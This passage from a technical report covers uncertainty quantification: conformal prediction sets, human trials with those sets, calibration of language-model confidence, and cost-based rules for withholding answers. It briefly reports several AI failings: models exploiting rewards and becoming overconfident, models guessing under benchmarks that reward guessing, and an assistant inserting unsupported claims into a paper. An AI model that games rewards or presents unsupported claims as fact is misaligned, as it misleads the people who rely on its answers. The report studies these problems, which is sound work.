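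Dietterich writes that these ranges account for noisy measurements, missing features and a badly chosen model, which all increase the errors on calibration data, but not for distribution shift or a lack of training data near the case at hand. The correction is the same for everyone, so it can't be larger for an unusual patient.

### What the percentage refers to

The 90% coverage is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. A different 99 photographs would have given a different threshold, and a finished app keeps the threshold it was given. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of such apps varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

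The average over cases matters more to a patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, using ranges with 95% coverage. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the total, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% coverage by being right for everyone else.

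Coverage can also vary with the length of the list. Suppose half of all photographs get a list of one condition, with 98% coverage, and the other half get a list of four, with 82% coverage. The average is 90%, so a user who sees four conditions and reads "90%" will be too confident. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar gap on tissue images. With 200 calibration cases, one method had 91% coverage overall but only 75% on the least reliable cases, even though it gave those cases larger sets.

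Specialists make this mistake too. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a 95% prediction set containing diseases B and D as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), Hullman, Wu and colleagues found published work that describes conformal sets as "personalized" uncertainty. They compare the error to a well-known misreading of 95% confidence intervals that even researchers make.

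### Why no method can promise 90% to each person

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual and still produce useful ranges. When features vary continuously, the ranges must have infinite average length. Earlier statisticians showed this, and Barber and colleagues build on their result.

This is because no earlier patient has exactly the same age, weight and blood pressure as the new one. Earlier patients are informative only if we assume that similar people have similar outcomes. Without that assumption, the outcome might change abruptly at this patient's exact values, and only an unlimited range would be sure to contain it.

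Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. One crude way to meet it is to give everyone a 99.5% range. At most 0.5% of ranges then miss, so even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, its miss rate would be at most 5%. However, this makes everyone's range very wide. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to hold for every conceivable group.

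The solution is to define the groups in advance and find a separate threshold for each, which multiplies the calibration data needed by roughly the number of groups. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, including a method that gets closer to individual coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions. A later section examines how prediction sets affect different groups.

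Developers can set a separate threshold for each possible answer, as well as for each group of people, and for a skin app this may be the most important step. If 1% of photographs show melanoma, the app's lists could miss every case and still have 90% coverage overall. To guarantee that the list includes melanoma for 99% of the photographs that show it, the developer needs a threshold based on those photographs alone, with at least 99 of them in the calibration data. With fewer, the position given by the formula is beyond the end of the sorted scores, and the app has to put melanoma on every list.

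### Variants for changing conditions

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. Hullman and colleagues describe two families of methods for this problem.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the cases seen in use. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 60, but only half of the app's users are. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older one gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight falls. The threshold is less precise because the 100 weighted cases carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

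This method assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, so that a photograph with given features is as likely to show eczema as before. It fails if a new disease with a similar rash starts to spread. It also fails if the developer gets the weights wrong, which is easy to do with images because the shift involves thousands of features instead of one age limit. Weighting cannot help with kinds of patients who are missing from the calibration data.

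Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the error rate after each outcome instead:

α_next = α_now + γ(α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ sets the size of the step. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.091, which makes the next set larger, while a success raises α from 0.10 to 0.101. Nine successes cancel one miss, so in the long run the miss rate settles near 10% however the conditions change.

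The adaptive method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A navigation service gets the actual trip time within the hour, but a skin app may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and it never gets one for users who saw "eczema" and didn't go to a doctor. The guarantee is also an average over time. A car's prediction ranges could miss repeatedly on the first snowy morning and still meet the target by missing less often over the following month. Even a system that gave every possible answer nine times and no answer the tenth time would meet a 90% target.

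### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 members of the public. Each participant named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each had either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list and hid the model's ranking and confidence.

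People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed answers on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were more accurate than people given no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. Speed did not change consistently.

Conformal sets may have had the advantage because their varying length signals uncertainty or because they were shorter on average (2.49 answers on the emotion task), and the trial can't separate these explanations. Length clearly mattered, since accuracy fell to 56.9% when Cresswell and colleagues raised the average to 2.77 in a follow-up with 50 new participants, using the same model and coverage. Sets with a single answer helped most, and there were fewer of them in the follow-up.

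The model alone would have scored 67.2% on the emotion task, and it also beat the assisted participants on the Wikipedia task. Having a person pick from the list made the result worse when the model's answer could safely have gone straight to the user. On photographs of objects the model recognised badly, such as bandages and buckets, people who saw its lists tended to do worse than people who didn't.

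In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 Americans a harder task. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels, and could search the full list if they disagreed with the model. Twelve of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The conformal sets had a target coverage of 95%. The table gives people's accuracy overall and on the difficult distorted images, where the shorter sets averaged 30 labels and the longer ones 91.

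| Help shown | All images | Difficult distorted images, shorter sets | Difficult distorted images, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% | 52% |
| One answer with its confidence | 63% | 17% | 41% |
| Ten answers with their confidence | 64% | 36% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 66% | 45% | 51% |

The overall advantage of conformal sets is small, and it depends on the high share of distorted images. On easy distorted images, people with sets got 79.5% right and people who saw one answer got 89.6%. On difficult images without distortion, people with sets got 74% right when the sets averaged eight labels and 53% when they averaged about 51. When people with sets mislabelled an undistorted image, the correct label was in their set 60% of the time, so many mistakes were not due to a lack of coverage.

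The results on distorted images are less reassuring about distribution shift than they look. Although the guarantee no longer applied, the sets for the chosen images grew long enough to contain the right label about 90% of the time or more. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not test what people do when coverage falls sharply, which is more dangerous for a patient.

In other experiments, people must choose an answer from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had 2,751 participants label images, and those who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could overrule it. Their system also searched for the coverage rate that gave people the best results, because at a higher rate the sets omit the correct answer less often but are longer. When the set does omit the correct answer, people restricted to it cannot be right. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support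 Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts the cases where a person would have succeeded alone but fails because of the set. It shows how to cap the rate of such harm, and that a tighter cap can lower accuracy.

The approach also works for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players whose options an AI had narrowed did about 30% better than players without help and over 2% better than the AI alone. The researchers tuned the number of options to the players' results, so the study is better evidence for shortlists in general than for a coverage guarantee. Shortlists may also make people feel less autonomous. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), participants with only one available action felt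 less autonomous than those with two, four or six, although they decided faster and better.

### Whether lay users can read a set or a range

A prediction set alone does not show which of its answers is most likely. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people use such a set. Some form their own opinion and check whether it is on the list, some consider only the listed answers, and some prepare for the worst one. A user may also treat all the answers as equally likely, so that "eczema or melanoma" looks like an even chance of cancer when the model gives eczema 80% and melanoma 16%.

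How much a list helps depends on what the reader knows. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two imaginary users. An expert recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. A guesser picks from the list at random, so the guesser's accuracy is the coverage divided by the length of the list. With 90% coverage and three answers, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. A patient who can't tell eczema from psoriasis is closer to the guesser, and would do better with only the model's top answer if that answer is right 60% of the time.

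Cresswell and colleagues found, encouragingly, that participants picked an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. But this match doesn't show that they understood the coverage, because rejecting 8% of sets helps only if those are the sets that missed the answer. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the sets, which a patient with one mole cannot do. The screen for the emotion task read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed emotions, which is true of the sets on average but not of each one.

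A more accurate label would be "Of every 100 people who use this app, about 90 get a list that includes their condition." The user would still have to work out what to do. It may be safer for the app to turn the list into advice, for example by recommending a doctor's visit whenever the list includes melanoma, provided the developer has set a separate threshold for melanoma.

### How conformal prediction meets the readiness criteria

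| Method | Labelled data | Access | Cost | Guarantee | Shift | Groups | Output for lay users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal sets | At least 9 cases for 90%; about 1,000 for a stable result | A score for every possible answer | Almost none | Coverage on average over cases | Fails without warning | No guarantee | A list, often without an order |
| Conformalised quantile regression | As above | Control of training for the two quantiles | Almost none beyond training | As above | Fails without warning | No guarantee | A range |
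| Separate thresholds | As above, for each group or answer | As for the basic method | Almost none | Coverage on average within each named group or answer | Fails without warning | Holds for named groups | As for the basic method |
| Weighted version | Calibration cases, plus unlabelled cases from use | As for the basic method | Estimating the weights | Holds if the weights are right | Handles a changed mix of cases only | No guarantee | As for the basic method |
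| Adaptive version | The true answer soon after each prediction | As for the basic method | Continual updating | Coverage on average over time | Recovers after a run of misses | No guarantee | A list or range that changes with recent errors |

Conformal prediction is ready for services that predict quantities, such as journey times, where the outcome is soon known. The adaptive version suits these services well, and an occasional miss does little harm. The calculation is also ready for medical apps, but a bare list of possible conditions is not suitable for patients. A developer who uses conformal prediction in a medical app needs separate thresholds for the dangerous conditions, fresh labelled cases to check coverage after release, and a rule that links each prediction set to an action the patient can take.

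## Confidence estimates from language models

Conformal prediction needs a score for every possible answer, but a chatbot advising a patient about a missed tablet writes free text and can phrase the same advice in thousands of ways. Developers can still estimate how likely its answer is to be right from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, the model's evaluation of its own answer, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or a confidence level that the model writes out.

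### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step a softmax gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens:

P(answer | question) = Π_t P(token_t | question, earlier tokens)

If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability the model gives that letter can serve as a confidence. For a sentence, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words) gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose a model gives 45% to "Take it now", 45% to "Take the tablet now" and 10% to "Skip it". Taking the tablet gets 90% in total, but no single wording gets more than 45%. Token probabilities require almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. However, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant,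 Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies that sell access to a model often withhold them.

A developer can avoid the problem of wording by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and using the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This measure, called P(True), requires one short extra query and access to that token's probability. A related measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model can answer correctly before it gives an answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites both as evidence that models can sometimes evaluate themselves.

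A model that cannot do a task may also be poor at judging whether an attempt succeeded. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 computer tasks 32 times, then asked models to rate the attempts and pick the best. Picking at random would have succeeded on 42.0% of tasks and picking perfectly on 85.0%. Picking by Qwen's own ratings succeeded on 54.2%, and picking by those of GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, succeeded on 64.6%. On a task from another benchmark, Qwen succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

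Agreement among repeated samples needs only the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement exposes the guessing. With longer answers, a developer has to recognise different wordings of the same advice. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model, and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups:

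H = −Σ_c p_c ln(p_c)

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten differently worded answers all mean "take the tablet now", H is 0. If seven mean that, two mean "skip it" and one means "call a pharmacist", H is about 0.80. Without grouping, H would be 2.30 in both cases because all ten wordings differ.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one, plus the computation needed to group them. Repeated sampling also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and the right answer is 1. Comparing models from different companies has a similar limitation. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' models on the same questions and found that they tended to fail together, although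 the strength of the correlation depended on how the answers were graded.

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for a number. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the output. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues prompt the model for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain that 25 means a random guess among four options. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that the number is just more generated text, which reflects how people talk about confidence and not how often they turn out to be right. That is a good reason to test the number, but it does not show that the number is useless. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cites earlier work in which stated confidence beat token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions.

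The language of the question also affects calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on exam questions. The two had about the same expected calibration error (ECE) in English, but in African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities.

### One number for a long answer

A reply about a missed tablet may identify the drug, give a time limit for taking it late, state a dose and list warning signs, so "90% confident" could mean that there is a 90% chance that all of these claims are right or that about nine in ten claims are right. If a reply makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

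Sánchez reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, produced accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. A single confidence score for the whole reply, high or low, would not have shown which parts were unsupported.

Giving each claim its own confidence is the obvious remedy, but early results are weak. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on trivia questions with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The claim-level method had a worse ECE (0.200) than Platt scaling of a single score (0.013). Platt scaling had an AUC of 0.495, no better than chance, and the claim-level method's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.549. Claims that depend on each other remain an open problem. For example, if the chatbot is describing the wrong drug, the time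 limit and the dose are probably wrong too.

### How training changes confidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a base model gives too little total probability to the texts it rates as likely, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the log-loss. Kalai and colleagues prove that the size of the mismatch between the total probability the model gives these texts and their actual frequency equals the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, so a model at a minimum of the loss has no mismatch. The proof concerns the loss on the whole distribution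 of text, so it does not apply to the image networks that Guo and colleagues found overconfident, which had nearly memorised a limited training set.

Calibration in this sense does not prevent falsehoods. A base model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is calibrated, but the date it produces will be wrong 364 times in 365. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that calibrated base models must make some false statements even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system can avoid such errors by answering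 from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match the distribution of text it learned from.

Post-training can reduce these errors but worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Research by Xie and colleagues, cited in Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), suggests that this happens because methods that optimise a reward push confidence too high as the model learns to exploit the reward, whereas training on example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated.

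### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess when they are unsure partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

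Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question, take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give zero for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance on each of the other 30. One admits ignorance on those 30 and the other guesses. Under ordinary grading the guesser wins by 76 points to 70. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point and the guesser falls to 52. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points and the guesser scores −140.

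Some newer benchmarks already penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access, scores right answers minus wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Claude Fable 5, notes that the model came first on this score and on factual recall, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score barely changed, at 0.57. To maximise this score, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is far too low a threshold for advice on a dose.

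Right-or-wrong grading helps explain why models guess, but it is less able to explain why they overstate their confidence. A lucky guess earns the same point whether the model labels it "20% sure" or "99% sure", so the grading neither rewards nor punishes an honest figure. To get honest figures, developers have to make the reward depend on the stated confidence as well as the answer.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

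Several training methods encourage calibrated confidence estimates by subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward. A model then maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual probability of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if it always states 70% confidence, and 0.30 if it always states 100%.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of training a language model to state its confidence, which differ in what they train the confidence to match. RLCR uses the correctness of a single answer, COREA uses the share of correct answers across several attempts at the same question, and DCPO mixes the two. In most of these methods the model states its confidence after answering, but in CoCA it does so before.

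Finlay and colleagues argue that the target for a model's stated confidence should depend on when the model states it. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve a question of this kind, but afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has produced. Their method, CALIBER, uses both estimates. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the earlier estimate is 75% in all eight. The target for the later estimate is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the two failures.

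On a set of mathematics problems, CALIBER cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model with 7 billion parameters by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single figure. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the most accurate method's. CALIBER also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on two of three benchmarks that differed from the training problems. The training rewards correct answers as well as calibration, because a model rewarded only for calibration could score well by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

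These results come from fairly small models and from questions that a program can mark, which excludes tasks such as advising a patient with several illnesses. Only a company that controls a model's training can use the method.

### Three tests of stated confidence

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, tests whether models can give accurate confidence estimates for their answers. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: physical puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models each answered every question three times.

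Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. The only human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. One volunteer can't represent people in general, and the gap between 0.103 and 0.105 is smaller than the variation between runs.

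The guessing baseline is easy to misread because a random guesser gets a good Brier score by stating low confidence and usually being wrong. A fairer comparison is a model that always states its own average accuracy a, which scores a(1 − a). Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so a constant 76% would have scored 0.182. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the guessing baseline, but its confidence was still informative because a constant would have scored 0.220. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213, against 0.212 for a constant, so varying its confidence did not improve its score overall.

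Larger models in a family were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning also tended to improve calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high (lower is better).

In Sánchez's September 2026 audit, models did work closer to a financial analyst's. They searched a folder of invented company documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so the figure was little help in identifying wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's confidence was more informative in the same condition, where 95% of the answers it marked 90 or above were right, compared with 65% of those it marked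 80 to 89.

Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a confidence of 80 or more. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With provisional corrections, the share falls to about 50%. These grading errors may also make GPT-5.6 Sol look somewhat more overconfident than it is.

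In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (November 2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each before trying. It settled nine (10.3%) of the 87 that proved to be clearly stated and still open, while its average forecast was 61.7%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

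The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would benefit from starting with the first group, but should not read "75%" as three chances in four. With only nine successes, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true ranking ability could range from slight to very good.

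### Why the results differ

Several of these studies used versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can compare roughly the same model across tasks. Sánchez also gave it an easier chart-reading test. Lee asked it to match three short handwritten answers about happiness to their writers' ages.

| Task | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
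| Documents, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Matching three texts to their authors | 64% | 63% |
| Open conjectures, forecast before trying (Ultra version) | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, but it stated nearly the same confidence for the harder documents, where it was wrong much more often. Suvarna and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they asked models to predict their success on computer tasks. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 15 on the harder one, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

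Timing also matters. Models in ConfidenceBench and the audit gave their confidence along with an answer, but the forecasts for the conjectures came before weeks of attempts, when a promising idea could easily look like a proof. The model also chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. This selection would make even forecasts with random errors look too high, because problems the model overrated were more likely to be kept. The study therefore exaggerates how overconfident the model would be on problems someone else picked.

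Models have two advantages on ConfidenceBench that they lack when answering a patient's question. Each benchmark question has four options, so even a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, and the prompt specifies what confidence to report when guessing.

A model's average confidence can also match its average accuracy even when its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are correct. In Lee's study, stated confidence was unrelated or inversely related to correctness in five of six models. Claude Fable 5, which was close to calibrated or slightly overconfident in the audit, was underconfident here, stating 67% confidence and getting 94% right. Lee used only three texts, so the study provides little evidence of how common these patterns are, but it shows that the direction of the error can change with the task.

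A correction fitted on one kind of question can therefore worsen calibration on another. Newer models also need to be tested separately, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which came out after the models in these three tests. Later models are not always better calibrated. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse in ConfidenceBench than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

### How the sources of confidence meet the readiness criteria

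Each of these sources produces a raw score that a developer can recalibrate with labelled cases, as with the classifiers in the second section.

| Source | Labelled data | Access | Cost | Guarantee | Shift | Groups | Output for lay users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Some, for recalibration | Token probabilities | Almost none | None | Post-training can distort them | Large errors in African languages | Usable for short fixed answers only |
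| Asking whether the answer is true | As above | Probability of one word | One short query | None | Weak where the model cannot judge the task | Unclear | A probability |
| Agreement among samples | As above | Text only | Several full answers, plus grouping | None | Misses errors that the model repeats | Unclear | "8 of 10 answers agreed", easily mistaken for an 80% chance of being right |
| Stated confidence | As above | Text only | A few extra words | None | Can stay high as tasks get harder | Larger errors than token probabilities in African languages | A number or a phrase |
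| Stated confidence after calibration training | Many questions with checkable answers | Control of training | A training run, then almost none | None | Better on two of three new benchmarks | Unclear | A number or a phrase |

A company that builds a health service on another firm's chatbot can usually estimate confidence only by measuring agreement among repeated answers or by asking the model to state its confidence. Stated confidence is the sensible place to start because it adds almost no expense. The company should first check whether the stated number separates right answers from wrong ones, using a few hundred of its own users' questions in total and covering each language it serves. If the model states 98% for every answer, recalibration can only replace that with another single figure, as in System A from the first section. In that case, repeated sampling is worth its cost for questions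 where a mistake could do harm.

The evidence supports using language models' confidence scores to decide which answers a pharmacist should check first, but not showing "98%" to a patient beside a dose unless the company has measured how often answers to that kind of question are right when they are marked 98%.

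## Withholding an answer or handing control to the user

A confidence score protects a user only if it changes what the system does. A chatbot that is 60% sure what a patient should do about a missed tablet can still answer, or it can say that it doesn't know and give a pharmacist's number. Research on models that may decline to answer dates back to 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021).

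*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a system to withhold an answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the input fits more than one answer, such as a photograph of a mole that could be harmless or cancerous. Novelty rejection applies when the training data contained few or no similar inputs. A low probability for the model's top answer can reveal ambiguity, but detecting novelty usually requires a separate check.

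### Safer options than a guess

An uncertain system can withhold its output (abstention), fall back on a simpler function, send the case to an expert or return control to the user. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, argue that a missing output is much easier to handle than a wrong one. A missing output is easy to detect, and engineers can plan the response in advance, whereas other parts of the system act on a wrong output because it looks like a right one. Similarly, a patient who asks a chatbot for a dose and gets no answer knows to ask elsewhere, but a patient who is told the wrong dose may take it.

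Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, simulated a fallback for lorries driving close together in a line. The safe gap depends on how hard the lorry in front can brake, which depends on the road's grip. Without an estimate of the grip, the lorry behind has to keep a gap long enough for the highest possible grip. A model can estimate the grip, but if its estimate is too low, the gap will be too short.

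The simplest design substitutes the worst-case value when the model's uncertainty exceeds a limit. A more flexible design uses the whole probability distribution to pick the lowest grip value that is safe enough. In both designs, the limit can depend on the situation. In the simulation, the acceptable risk was 1 in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and 1 in a million otherwise.

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the worst-case assumption required an average gap of 14.7 metres. The fixed limit reduced it to 12.6 metres, and the flexible design with a variable limit to 10.4 metres, 29% below the worst case. With a reaction time closer to a human's (0.8 seconds), the best design reduced the gap by 13%. Groß and colleagues assumed the weather, the grip and the model's errors, so these figures estimate what such designs could gain. Proving for the safety case that a real model stays within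 one in a million is much harder.

### When to withhold an answer

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 100 and a handover to a person costs 5. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected cost of 100(1 − p), and a handover costs 5 whatever p is. The system should withhold the answer when

100(1 − p) > 5, which means p < 0.95.

In general, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − h/e, where h is the cost of a handover and e is the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states in a form that lets the handover cost vary from case to case. For example, a handover to a pharmacist costs more at night than at noon, so the threshold should be lower at night.

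*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision to answer depends only on whether the system's confidence is above or below the threshold. Miscalibration therefore does harm when it moves a case across the threshold. If a wrong answer has a loss of 100, a handover 5 and a correct answer 0, the threshold is 95%. A system that states 96% confidence but has only an 80% chance of being right will answer at an expected loss of 20, when a handover would have a loss of 5. A system that states 90% confidence but has a 99% chance of being right will hand over at a loss of 5, when answering would have an expected loss of 1. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error because an answer that should have been withheld can add up to 95 to the expected loss, while an unnecessary handover adds at most 5.

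A single confidence threshold is too simple when some errors are worse than others. In the earlier example of cancer screening, the expected penalty was 100p for reporting "healthy" and 1 − p for reporting "cancer", where p is the probability of cancer. If the app can also refer the user to a doctor, with a penalty of 0.5, then referral has the lowest expected penalty for any p between 0.5% and 50%. An app that withheld only answers below 95% confidence would tell a user with a 2% chance of cancer that they were healthy instead of referring them.

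### What a threshold gains and loses

Raising the threshold removes errors but leaves more people without an answer. Researchers usually call the share of cases answered "coverage", but this is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set, so "answer rate" is a clearer name. A risk–coverage curve plots the selective risk, which is the error rate among delivered answers, against the answer rate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, because the user gets no sign that anything is wrong.

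A developer draws the curve by sorting labelled test cases from the system's most confident answer to its least, then recalculating the error rate as the threshold falls. Suppose a system gets eight of ten cases right, and its two errors rank sixth and ninth in confidence. The table compares it with a system that makes the same errors but ranks them last.

| Answer rate | Error rate, errors sixth and ninth | Error rate, errors last |
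|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

In this example, the system has a higher error rate when it answers 90% of cases than when it answers all of them, because it withholds a right answer and still gives both wrong ones.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the average selective risk over evenly spaced answer rates. It is 0.086 for the first system and 0.031 for the second. The average includes answer rates that no service would use, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a test of abstention on scientific questions, also reports the risk at answer rates of 80% and 90%. A developer should also draw the curve for each group of users, since one threshold can withhold far more answers from some groups than from others.

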